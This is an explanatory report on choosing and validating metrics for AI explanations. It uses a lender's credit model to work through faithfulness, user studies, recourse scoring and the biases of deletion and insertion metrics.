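# Choosing metrics for the goals of AI explanations, and the biases of common metrics

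## Explanation goals, properties and metrics

Explainable AI is a field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems intelligible to people. It produces explanations, such as charts, sentences or highlighted words, that accompany an output and give some account of why the system produced it. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which derive their decision rules from past data and whose calculations are usually too long for anyone to follow. Evaluating an explanation means finding out whether it serves the purpose someone wanted it for. People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one well may be useless for another.

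Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) argue in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US standards agency NIST, that the audience shapes the purpose of an explanation, and the purpose shapes its detail and format. For example, a lender might use a model that estimates the chance that an applicant will default and recommends refusing the loan when that chance passes a threshold. Applicants want to know why the lender refused them, whether their record contains a mistake, and what they could change. Loan officers need to know when to overrule the model's recommendation. Developers want to predict how the model will treat new applications and find its faults. The regulator wants to know whether the stated reasons are the real ones and whether the model discriminates.

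In the United States, a creditor that refuses credit must send the applicant a notice stating the "principal reasons", and these must accurately describe factors the creditor actually considered or scored. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, report that the consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and narrowed other parts of the regulation in 2026, but that the duty to give reasons remains. In the EU, the data protection regulation and the Consumer Credit Directive also affect credit scoring. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) objects that some explanations are clear only to readers who understand higher mathematics, which few applicants do.

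### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant with a credit score of 580, an annual income of $28,000 and existing debt of $10,000. The lender could explain the refusal in at least four ways.

| Form | What the explanation might look like |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Credit score −0.35; income −0.25; existing debt −0.15; length of employment +0.10 |
| Rationale | Credit score and income |
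| Counterfactual | "We would have approved this loan if your income were $36,000." |
| Self-explanation | "I refused this application because the credit score is low and the income leaves little room for repayments." |

An attribution gives each input feature a score for its influence on one output. The file and the scores in the table come from a case study in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025). Negative scores count against the applicant. The scores were calculated with SHAP, a widely used method that divides the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for some reference among the features.

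A rationale names a subset of the input as the basis of the output, without scoring how important each part is. People often make one by keeping the top few features of an attribution. Rationales can be ambiguous. Shanklin and colleagues point out that "credit score and income", given as the rationale for a refusal, could mean that the refusal depends on those two features or that those two would be enough to produce it. One of these can be true of a model while the other is false.

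The counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. It reveals little about how the model works, but it is easy to check by running the model again with an income of $36,000.

A self-explanation is a language model's own written account of why it gave an answer, so the lender can only have one if a language model judged the application. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) did this with three small open models and public loan records in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. Many lenders would more likely keep a conventional scoring model, compute attributions, and have a language model write them up. The result looks like a self-explanation, but the language model that wrote it had no part in the decision.

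### From goal to number

A design goal is what an explanation should achieve for a specific audience, such as helping applicants find errors in their records or helping developers predict the model's decisions. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) recommends listing these goals for each audience, because no single definition of a good explanation covers every use.

A property is a quality of the explanation that people think serves a goal. Two examples are simplicity and faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity and which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, group the field's terms into two pairs. An explanation is easy to understand if it is unambiguous and compact, and it is faithful if it is correct and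 complete, meaning that it contains enough to work out the model's output. The attribution in the table is compact but incomplete, because nobody could use it to compute the model's decision on another file.

A metric is a procedure that turns a property or a goal into a number. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, stress that a property can be turned into a metric in several ways, none of them exact, so two metrics for the same property can favour different explanations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review by David Dembinsky and colleagues, identified more than 400 metrics and grouped them into 41 families. Most metrics are proxies, which replace the goal with something easier to measure, on the assumption that the two are correlated.

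That assumption can fail even when the metric works as intended. Shanklin and colleagues give an example that fits the lender. A refused applicant has four marks against them: a short credit history, heavy use of available credit, a past delinquency and several recent credit inquiries. The model's score is the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of default to the chance of repayment), so a higher score means a greater risk of default. The delinquency adds 3 to the score and the inquiries add 2.5. The short history and the heavy credit use add 4, but only when they occur together. A SHAP-type attribution method splits this joint effect evenly, giving 2 to each factor.

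A notice with room for two reasons will therefore name the delinquency and the inquiries. No other two-reason notice ranks higher on a metric based on how much of the score the named factors account for under this split. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that entry was a clerical mistake, the top-ranked notice gives the applicant no reason to check it, and so fails at the goal of helping applicants find consequential errors.

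If the lender ranks factors by what correcting each one alone would do, it can miss factors that caused a penalty. For example, if the model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute none of the penalty to either factor, even though the two of them caused it. Neither ranking is right for every model, so the lender has to decide what the notice is for before choosing one.

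A counterfactual explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless if it requires a change nobody can make, as Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a paper arguing that explainability research has neglected its foundations. For example, "We would have approved this loan if you were ten years older" may be true, but the applicant can't act on it. An explanation can also please its readers while misrepresenting the model. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, passed the top four attributions for a credit application to a language model and asked for two or three plain sentences. In the case they audited, the text read well but presented three of the four factors as raising the risk when the attributions had them lowering it. One case with a very small model by current standards is little evidence of how often such reversals happen,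 but it does show that a readability score would not catch them.

### Why there is no answer key

The lender can check its model's predictions by waiting to see who defaults, but it has no comparable record for checking an explanation. Full access to the model does not fix this, because the model's parameters are not reasons for its predictions. Markus and colleagues argue that explanations computed after the fact have no ground truth to be compared with, because nobody knows the model's real inner workings.

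An explanation can agree with expert opinion and still misdescribe the model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that cause an outcome in the world from the features that influence the model. Suppose unstable employment causes defaults, but the lender's model uses length of credit history as a stand-in. An explanation that cites employment would match the world and satisfy an experienced loan officer, but it would be wrong about the model. Checking explanations against expert opinion is nevertheless common. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% said they did it, and the same share said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

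A more direct approach is to change the input and observe the output. To see how much income mattered, we can remove it and score the application again. But the model needs a number for income, and a careless replacement produces an applicant unlike any in the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem with synthetic data, designed so that they can remove a component cleanly and treat the resulting change in output as its true importance. They tested nine explanation methods this way and found significant limitations. Synthetic data is a real improvement on having no ground truth, but a method that does well on it may not do well on the lender's data.

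Even this answer key depends on a choice. Under its rule, removing either factor for the applicant with the short history and heavy credit use lowers the score by 4, so each gets an importance of 4, whereas the SHAP-type method gave each 2. The two methods disagree even though nothing about the model is hidden. The choice of comparison group also matters. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), the leading reason for a low score changed with the approved applicants used for comparison, and revolving credit ranked first against those with more similar delinquency histories. US rules permit more than one such comparison. The answer key is therefore missing partly because some facts are hidden and partly because the question is not fully specified. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "be faithful" leaves open which claim an explanation makes and which alternatives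 to test it against, and that the explanation's intended use has to determine both.

Self-explanations face the same difficulty. AlMarri and colleagues found that their language models' statements about which features mattered often failed to match SHAP values computed for the same models. The comparison was loose, because the models judged each feature in general and not for a particular applicant. They treat the mismatch as a warning sign, which seems right, but SHAP is itself one of the methods that need checking. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to construct example answers for training, and acknowledges this limitation by calling them "pseudo-faithful".

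### Three settings for an evaluation

Without an answer key, the lender has to gather indirect evidence, some of which costs more than the rest. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations by who takes part and what they do, and most later work uses this scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. The lender would have its loan officers decide actual files, some with explanations and some without, and count the bad recommendations they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest also comparing the results with those from explanations written by people. This experiment tests the goal itself, so success is strong evidence that the explanations work. But it uses up expert time and needs careful design, and its results apply mainly to the lender's own officers and task.

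In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might predict the model's decision from an explanation, say what would have to change to reverse it, or pick the better of two explanations. Participants are cheaper and easier to find, and the experimenter can isolate one factor, such as time pressure. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants see a chart of what contributed to the refusal of a loan applicant named Alex, then answer questions such as whether on-time payment is the most important factor for *all* applicants. The chart covers only Alex, so participants who think it answers that question have misunderstood it. In any such study, the simplified task may omit something that matters in practice, such as in a loan officer's work.

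Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a score from a formal definition of quality, such as the number of features in an explanation. The lender can run it overnight on all its files and repeat it after each change to the model. The score is evidence about a goal only if someone has already shown that the two are related. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend this setting once experiments with people have validated the measure, and also when the method is immature or human experiments would be unethical.

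Researchers have mostly relied on computed scores rather than user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample. The survey also left out human-computer interaction venues, where user studies are more common, but the gap is wide even with these limitations. Computed scores still have value, but many papers use them to support claims about usefulness to people, and Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim.

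### Four classes of strategy

The settings describe who takes part in an evaluation, not what it measures. Gomes and colleagues offer four classes of strategy for what to measure and pair them with design goals.

Mental-model strategies measure whether people understand how the system works. A mental model is a person's internal picture of a system, and researchers can test it by asking the person to predict what the system will do or where it will do badly. The lender could show loan officers ten new applications and ask which ones the model will refuse.

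Satisfaction and usefulness strategies measure whether people are content with the explanations, trust and rely on the system, and benefit from it. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines explanation satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* they understand, which is not the same as understanding. The lender could ask refused applicants to rate their notices, or record how often officers follow the model's advice.

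Performance strategies cover measurable properties of the system in operation, including its speed, its confidence scores and how well it protects users from errors. The lender could measure how many seconds each explanation adds to a decision.

Faithfulness strategies measure whether explanations match what the model does. For the applicant in the table, the lender could replace the $28,000 income with a typical approved applicant's income and check whether the score changes by about as much as the attribution implies.

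These categories overlap. Gomes and colleagues list the ability to predict the system's behaviour under mental models and the predictability of its decisions under faithfulness, and the same experiment can test both. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) judges language models' self-explanations by whether they help other models predict what the explaining model will do. It finds gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, though some explanations were highly misleading. Results are harder to interpret when people make the predictions. A loan officer may ignore the explanation and still predict the lender's model well from long experience of lending, or may predict badly because a faithful explanation was too hard to follow.

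## Choosing metrics for a design goal

The four classes of strategy give the lender a long menu of things to measure. To choose from it, the lender can start with the decision that an explanation should improve and work towards a number:

1. Name the audience.
2. Name the decision that the explanation should improve.
3. State a claim about that improvement that could prove false.
4. Describe what an observer would see if the claim were true.
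5. Choose the metric, the control condition and the passing score.

Stating the claim is usually the hardest step. "Our explanations make the model transparent" can't be shown to be false, because nobody has said what would count as failure. In a five-point checklist for explainability papers, Moshkovitz and colleagues say the main claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some possible experiment could refute it. They also warn against vague claims such as "helps trust".

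The control condition is the comparison group, and it determines what a good result means. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, reviewed 226 papers and found that most user experiments compare people who see explanations with people who see none. That comparison shows whether adding explanations helped, but not whether their content did. People may respond well even to an empty reason. In one experiment the survey describes, more people complied with a request when it came with a meaningless justification. If the lender claims that the content of its explanations helps, the control group should get placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but carry no useful information, such as "We refused this application because it did not meet our criteria for approval."

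Comparing the same people before and after they see explanations is weaker evidence, because they may have improved with practice. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a research seminar on evaluation, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) raise a similar problem for experiments with developers. A model that improves after its developers read explanations might have improved anyway, so the experiment also needs developers who work without explanations.

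The passing score is the smallest improvement that would justify using the explanations. Mangold, Zietz and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-Centered Explainable AI Systems*, recommend a similar sequence of user group, goals, research questions and metrics, but they don't include a passing score. Without one, the lender could call almost any positive result a success. In Mohseni and colleagues' process, however, design teams compare results with requirements set at the start to decide whether to keep redesigning.

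### Four goals at the lender

Predictability is the easiest goal to work through. Developers need to predict what the model will do so they can decide which kinds of application to send for manual review. The claim is that developers who study past decisions with explanations will predict new decisions better than developers who study the same decisions without them. The metric is the share of new decisions they predict correctly. If the model approves 80% of applications, a developer who always answers "approve" will score 80%, so the test should contain equal numbers of approvals and refusals. It should also leave out explanations of the new decisions, because a column of negative scores would reveal a refusal. The lender might set the passing score at ten percentage points above the control group, which is two more correct predictions in every 20.

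Transparency needs more narrowing, because Gomes and colleagues define it as users understanding how the system works, and no applicant needs to understand all of that. A refused applicant does need to decide whether to dispute an entry in their record. To test whether an explanation helps with this decision, the lender could give volunteers fictional files, some containing a wrong entry that caused the refusal, and count how many volunteers dispute it. Rerunning the model with the entry corrected would confirm that the error mattered. The control group would get a placebic notice of the same length. The lender should also count disputes over correct entries, because otherwise a notice that led everyone to dispute everything would get a perfect score. The lender might require the explanation to raise the share of errors found by 15 points, while raising needless disputes by no more than five.

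Asking the volunteers whether they understood the notice would measure only whether they felt they understood it. Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring that as well, because people who wrongly think they understand a system may misuse it.

When the design goal is trust, the lender wants its loan officers to accept the model's good recommendations and overrule the bad ones, not simply to trust the model more. This is a claim about reliance, which is behaviour. Stumpf and colleagues point out that reliance can indicate trust but doesn't entail it, since an officer may follow the model only because a manager insists.

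The lender therefore needs to measure both the share of good recommendations that officers accept and the share of bad ones that they overrule. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are good. An officer who follows all 100 gets 90 files right. If explanations lead the officer to overrule five of the ten bad recommendations, but also six of the good ones, the total falls to 89. Whether that is a loss depends on how much each kind of mistake costs, and the passing score should reflect those costs. The control group would see the recommendations without explanations, and another group could work without the model. To tell which recommendations were good, the lender would have to use old loans with known outcomes, which leaves out the applicants it refused.

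Gomes and colleagues define fairness management, a goal for developers, as detecting bias in the data and the use of protected attributes, such as sex or ethnicity, in decisions. The developers must decide whether to block a model's release. To test whether explanations help, the lender could train several versions of its model, build into some of them a rule that uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, and ask developers which to block. A control group would have the same data and the approval rates for each ethnic group, but no explanations. The explanations would pass the test if developers who had them blocked clearly more of the faulty versions than the control group did, without blocking more of the sound ones.

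Even a clear pass would only show that developers can find this kind of fault, not that the model is fair. Stumpf and colleagues note that a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can only partly check whether outcomes are fair. They add that explanations of a model usually can't show whether the whole decision process is designed fairly, or whether applicants were told enough about it.

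### Pairing goals with user groups

Published pairings of goals with measures can save some of this work. Mohseni and colleagues sort eight goals by user group:

- **AI novices** use AI products without technical expertise. Their goals are transparency, trust and reliance, reducing bias, and awareness of how a system uses their data.
- **Data experts** use machine learning for analysis, research or decisions. They want to inspect models, and to tune them and choose between them.
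- **AI experts** build the models and the explanation methods. They want to understand how models work and to debug them.

They pair these goals with five kinds of measure: mental models, the usefulness of explanations and satisfaction with them, trust and reliance, the joint performance of person and AI on a task, and computed measures such as faithfulness. Broadly, explanations for novices are evaluated with controlled experiments and questionnaires about understanding, satisfaction and trust. Explanations for data experts are evaluated with case studies of real work, and evaluation for AI experts relies more on computed measures. Joint task performance applies to all three groups.

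At the lender, applicants are clearly novices and developers are AI experts. Loan officers fit less well. They are data experts because they know lending and use the model to make decisions, but trust and reliance is listed as a goal for novices. Mohseni and colleagues report rarely finding trust measured as a core outcome for experts. A lender that chose metrics by user group alone could therefore skip measuring trust and reliance, which matters most for its officers. The regulator isn't in any of the groups. Mohseni and colleagues say that the grouping is mainly for convenience and that the goals overlap, so it is safer to start from the decision than from the job title.

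Mangold and colleagues extend the scheme using 65 user studies. They add responsible use, acceptance and user experience as goals for novices, and collaboration with the AI and task performance as goals for data experts. The goals for data experts suit loan officers better. But 56 of the 65 studies tested only novices, and none tested AI experts. Mangold and colleagues matched metrics to goals by how often studies had used them together, so a match shows that a metric is commonly used for a goal, not that it measures the goal well.

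Mohseni and colleagues warn against using one measure for several goals. They avoided this in their own project, an assistant that helps readers spot fake news, by measuring how much readers said they trusted the assistant, how often they agreed with it, whether the stories they shared were true, and how well they could guess its output. Readers who often agreed with the assistant could have been relying on it sensibly or blindly, and checking whether the stories they shared were true helps to distinguish the two.

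### Pairing goals with strategy classes

Gomes and colleagues extend this work to five audiences, adding regulators and the companies that insure or finance a system. They list 19 goals for these audiences and pair the goals with the four strategy classes. This report adds the last row of the table below for the goals they don't pair with any class.

| Strategy class | Design goals |
|---|---|
| Mental models | Transparency, bias mitigation, privacy awareness, curiosity, predictability |
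| Satisfaction and usefulness | Trust, curiosity, evaluation |
| Performance | Debugging, improvement, safety, evaluation |
| Faithfulness | Debugging, verifiability, compliance, accountability, evaluation |
| *No class* | Bias/fairness management, interactivity and personalisation, model visualisation and inspection, model tuning and selection, adoption, enlightenment |

Six of the 19 goals are missing from the pairing, including all four that Gomes and colleagues list for researchers and domain experts. The most serious omission for the lender is bias/fairness management, a developer goal. The nearest substitute is bias mitigation, an end-user goal that they pair with mental models. A test of mental models would show whether people understand how the model uses data, but developers could pass it and still not notice that postcode stands in for ethnicity.

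By contrast, "evaluation", which means helping an insurer or investor judge the system, appears in three of the four classes. An investor has good reasons to care about users' satisfaction, the system's performance and the faithfulness of its explanations. But without guidance on combining the three, a company seeking money could report whichever looked best.

The pairing also links goals to whole classes of tests, not to particular ones. Debugging appears under performance, but none of the tests suggested there, such as measuring the delay that explanations add, shows whether a developer found a fault. A test suggested under faithfulness, whether explanations help to isolate the source of an error, is much closer to that goal. The table is a useful reminder of what to consider, but the lender still has to write its own claim and check that the test could refute it.

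### Scoring the result of a task

A different approach is to define the metric by what happens after someone uses the explanation. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

*M*(*e*) = E[*φ*(result after a person uses explanation *e*)]

Here *φ* is a score for the result, such as accuracy, and E is the average over pairs of people and AI systems drawn from the population of interest. Because that population is part of the definition, an average over students recruited online is a different quantity from an average over the lender's own officers, even if both groups see the same explanations.

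Kenny and colleagues apply the form to five purposes:

| Purpose | What the metric scores | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | The AI system after a person revises it | Accuracy of the model after developers repair it |
| Knowledge extraction | The person, working alone after learning from the AI | Trainee officers' accuracy without the model |
| Reliance calibration | The person and AI working together | Accuracy of officers' final decisions |
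| Actionable recommendation | Whether the person follows advice, times the benefit | Gains to refused applicants |
| System engagement | How much the person uses the system | Visits to the lender's app |

They accept that there may be other purposes. Predictability fits the general form easily if *φ* is the share of the model's decisions that a developer predicts correctly. Engagement is a doubtful goal for a lender, since a confusing explanation may keep applicants returning to its app. The regulator wants the stated reasons to be the real ones, and this goal doesn't fit the form well because a false reason can still lead to a good result.

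Scores of this kind mean little on their own. Kenny and colleagues recommend ranking several explanations alongside a control with no explanation, and they care more about the ranking than the scores. They cite an experiment by Warren and colleagues that taught people to make predictions about blood alcohol. People who learned from counterfactual explanations were right 63.6% of the time, compared with 61.4% for causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. The best explanations added 4.6 points, but a ranking doesn't show whether that gain is worth having. The lender has to pay for its explanations, so it still needs to set a minimum score for them.

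### Advice for a refused applicant

Recourse is the field's term for what a person can do to get a better decision. Kenny and colleagues score advice about recourse by multiplying two quantities for each person, then averaging over everyone who received the advice:

*M*(*e*) = E[Follows × Benefit]

"Follows" is 1 if the person takes the advice and 0 otherwise. Suppose the lender would have approved the applicant with an income of $28,000 and debts of $10,000 if they had earned $36,000 or paid off $4,000 of the debt. The lender tries both pieces of advice on many similar applicants. Only 20% follow the income advice, gaining $1,000 on average, while 50% follow the debt advice, gaining $800 on average.

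- Income advice: 0.20 × $1,000 = $200 per applicant
- Debt advice: 0.50 × $800 = $400 per applicant

The debt advice scores twice as high as the income advice, although the income advice requires a smaller percentage change in the applicant's current figures (29% against 40%). A metric that gave higher scores to smaller percentage changes would have ranked the income advice first.

The $1,000 has to be the average gain among people who follow the advice. If it were instead the average that all applicants would gain by following it, and the 20% who did follow it gained only $400 each, the score would be $80, not $200. The multiplication therefore has to come before the averaging.

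The result also depends on what the lender counts as a benefit. Suppose most people who follow the income advice already had extra hours available, so following it costs them only $100, while people who pay off debt go without things worth $500 to them. After subtracting these costs, the income advice scores 0.20 × $900 = $180 and the debt advice scores 0.50 × $300 = $150, which reverses the ranking. The size of the change may therefore matter after all, because it can affect the applicant's costs. Kenny and colleagues also allow the benefit to include the interest that the bank earns. A lender that includes it should report the applicants' share separately, or advice that mainly profits the bank could rank highest.

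A control group makes the comparison harder, because applicants who receive no advice have nothing to follow. The lender can avoid this problem by recording what every applicant gains over the next year, however they achieve it. Some would have paid off their debts without advice, so the lender shouldn't credit the advice for those gains.

### Task results or general properties

Kenny and colleagues argue that most proxy metrics reveal little about whether an explanation is useful. Their example is the common practice of choosing the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, which often produces advice people can't or won't follow. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly criticize metrics that are mathematically precise but meaningless in practice. Only 35.3% of the people they surveyed used quantitative metrics to evaluate explanations, which the researchers attribute to the fact that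 the metrics haven't been shown to be relevant to real work.

Scores for general properties, such as faithfulness or simplicity, are also useful because they take little computation and let researchers compare many methods on the same terms. A task result applies to one audience, task and model, so the lender may have to repeat the experiment when any of them changes. Some results, such as loan repayments, also take years to arrive. Kenny and colleagues concede that experiments with people are expensive and hard to reproduce, and propose replacing some of the participants with language models. Gomes and colleagues also consider computed scores desirable, but add that the field has no agreed way to measure how accurately an explanation captures a model.

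Human judgement can also mislead. Mohseni and colleagues report the argument that people prefer simple explanations, so relying on their judgement may produce explanations that are persuasive but inaccurate. On this view, researchers should test faithfulness computationally rather than by asking people. The argument is strong against satisfaction ratings but weaker against task results, because an officer who finds an explanation persuasive can still get the file wrong, and the metric will record the mistake.

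Moshkovitz and colleagues make the most practical proposal, which is to treat each easily measured property of an explanation as a hypothesis about what helps people do a particular task. For example, the lender might suspect that officers make better decisions with shorter explanations. It could test versions with three, six and twelve factors and check whether the shorter ones led to better decisions. If they did, it could use length as a routine check until the model or the task changed. Three versions are too few for much confidence, though, because even if length and decision quality were unrelated, their rankings would match one time in six by chance. With five versions, the chance falls to one in 120.

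Recourse provides a partial example. Kenny and colleagues describe a study by Tominaga and colleagues in which Japanese participants imagined that a lender had refused them a loan and rated possible changes to their circumstances. People were moderately more willing to make smaller changes. The size of a change therefore gives some indication of whether people will follow advice, but it doesn't measure how much they would gain. Participants also only said what they would do. Kenny and colleagues' own recourse test measured willingness the same way and treated the benefit as constant, so even this test of a task-based metric relied on a proxy.

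### One metric or two

One metric is enough when it measures the goal itself and the lender claims nothing beyond that goal. If developers want explanations only to help them repair the model, the lender can compare the models they repair with and without explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that even faithfulness may be unnecessary when a person only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. An explanation that misdescribed the model could still help officers if it drew their attention to doubtful files.

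A refusal notice needs a faithfulness metric because a clear notice can still be wrong, and a comprehension quiz because an accurate one can still be useless to applicants. The two metrics should come from different families so that they don't share a weakness. Two satisfaction questionnaires, for example, might give similar results only because people like short explanations.

The regulator also needs more than one metric. For audits, Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring the auditor's actual understanding, the faithfulness and stability of the explanations (whether similar inputs get similar explanations), and how many kinds of case they cover. They also recommend measuring the auditor's trust in the system, which is harder to defend. An auditor who discovers discrimination should trust the system less, so low trust may mean the explanations worked.

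When a goal needs both faithfulness and a test with people, faithfulness usually comes first, because trust in an unfaithful explanation rests on false information about the model. Amengual-Alcover, Jaume-i-Capó and colleagues, who adapt Mohseni and colleagues' framework to health care in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that such trust is irrelevant because the prediction itself may be wrong. Their reason isn't quite right, since a correct prediction can come with an unfaithful explanation. Testing faithfulness first also saves the cost of recruiting people to judge explanations that the lender will have to discard. But Amengual-Alcover and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have criticised many faithfulness metrics as unreliable, so the lender should use this first test to reject clear failures, not to choose between explanations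 with similar scores.

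## Testing faithfulness by removing features

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the model's score more than removing the others. Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, measure this. They are among the most popular faithfulness metrics, and related metrics such as comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity also work by altering the input. Most of the evidence about these metrics comes from image classifiers, where the features are pixels or patches, but the same problems arise with a loan file that has ten features.

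### From a ranking to a curve

Deletion has four steps:

1. Rank the features from most to least important, according to the attribution.
2. Swap the top feature for a replacement value, such as zero or the average, and record the model's score.
3. Replace the second feature as well, record the score again, and continue until no original features remain.
4. Plot the scores and take the area under the curve.

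In deletion, the score should fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the real features, most important first. The score should rise early, so a larger area is better.

Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define both areas as averages over all *N* steps. In simplified notation, where *f* is the model's score and *k* runs from 1 to *N*:

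Deletion = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(input with its top *k* features replaced)

Insertion = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(replacement values with the top *k* features restored)

As they point out, both metrics depend only on the order of the features. If income keeps its place in the ranking, giving it an attribution of −0.25 produces the same result as giving it −0.05. Neither metric can therefore test whether the sizes of the attributions are right.

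For the refused applicant with the $28,000 income, the lender would track the model's estimate of default risk while replacing one factor after another. It would start with the credit score, which counted most against the applicant, followed by income and existing debt. Length of employment would come last because it counted in the applicant's favour. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, advise tracking the score rather than the model's accuracy, because an attribution explains the score for one class, whereas accuracy also depends on the scores of the other classes.

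Papers differ on whether a larger or smaller deletion area is better. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion to language models, removing 5% of the text at each of 20 steps. It records how often the predicted class flips, so a larger area is better.

### How the replacement value picks the winner

Suppose a linear model multiplies three features by the weights 2, 5 and 1 and adds the results. An input of (4, 1, 3) scores 8 + 5 + 3 = 16. One attribution method ranks the features by weight times input, which puts the first feature on top. Another ranks them by weight alone, which puts the second on top. For each method, the table adds up the model's scores after each deletion, and a lower total is better.

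| What "removal" does | Ranking | Scores after each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the feature to zero | Weight times input | 8, 3, 0 | **11** |
| Sets the feature to zero | Weight | 11, 3, 0 | 14 |
| Lowers the feature by one unit | Weight times input | 14, 9, 8 | 31 |
| Lowers the feature by one unit | Weight | 11, 9, 8 | **28** |

The model and the input are the same throughout, and the model is fully known, but which ranking wins depends on what "removal" means. Insertion gives the same two winners: ranking by weight times input leads 37 to 34 when removal means setting a feature to zero, and ranking by weight leads 44 to 41 when it means changing the feature by one unit.

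Both rankings are valid. Weight times input shows how much each feature added to the score compared with a value of zero, while weight alone shows how much the score would change if the feature changed a little. Wang and Wang argue that a metric is a fair test of an explanation only when the two have the same goal. A loan officer asking what made up a score needs the ranking by weight times input, while an applicant asking what a small improvement would achieve is closer to needing the ranking by weight.

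In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) set out to prove the general result for linear models. They show that when removed features are replaced with zero, methods that rank features by weight times input get the best possible deletion score. These methods include Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference input to the real one, and RISE, which averages the model's responses to many randomly masked copies of an image. They conclude that when removed features are replaced with random noise, methods that rank features by weight get the best score.

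The second proof needs a correction. The added noise lies between 0 and 1, so in the example above it would raise the score. Ranking by weight would then give average scores of 18.5, 19.5 and 20, which is the worst possible result. Ranking by weight is best when the change lowers the features, as in the one-unit example. The main conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on the replacement value.

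The same thing happens with large models. Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, using over 2,000 images and 11 replacement values. The values included plain colours, noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequencies. The deletion ranking changed so much between values that a researcher could favour one method by choosing the value.

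Zero is an especially poor replacement value for loan files, because it is about the worst income an applicant can have but the best number of past delinquencies. If the lender replaces the $28,000 income with zero, the estimated risk will probably rise, and the attribution will get a worse deletion score for correctly naming low income as a reason for refusal. A typical approved applicant's values make more sense, since the lender has to explain in the notice why it didn't approve this applicant.

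### Scores earned on strange inputs

Insertion looked much more stable in the same experiments. Over 14,000 explanations of the ResNet50, the attribution methods kept roughly the same ranking whichever replacement value the researchers used. But the cause of this stability is itself a problem, because insertion starts from an image with no real content, which is out of distribution, and favours the methods that get the model out of that state in the fewest steps.

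Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the model's internal representation. They report that 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score comes from more normal ones. They appear to have chosen 80% as a cut-off for marking where most of the score builds up, so it is safer to read the figure as "most". A high insertion score may therefore largely reflect how the model handles nearly blank images. The stability was also weaker on a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement value.

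Deletion can also mislead by giving the model unusual inputs. Wang and Wang removed pixels from images and tracked the scores of VGG-16, an older classifier. Removing pixels at random lowered the score faster at first than removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights smooth regions. By this metric, a random ranking was the better explanation. This is probably because random removal leaves isolated specks all over the image, which the model never saw in training. The three attribution methods that did best also picked out isolated pixels.

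To separate the two effects, Wang and Wang removed pixels at random from within the region that Grad-CAM ranked highest. This lowered the score faster than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order or purely at random. Grad-CAM had therefore found pixels that mattered, but the metric also gave better results when the removed pixels were scattered, which has nothing to do with faithfulness.

A good replacement value should remove information without making the input strange. Picard and colleagues found that none of their 11 values did both well. The better a value removed information, the further it pushed images from the training data. Images made entirely of a replacement value look empty to people, but the classifier confidently assigned most of them to a class.

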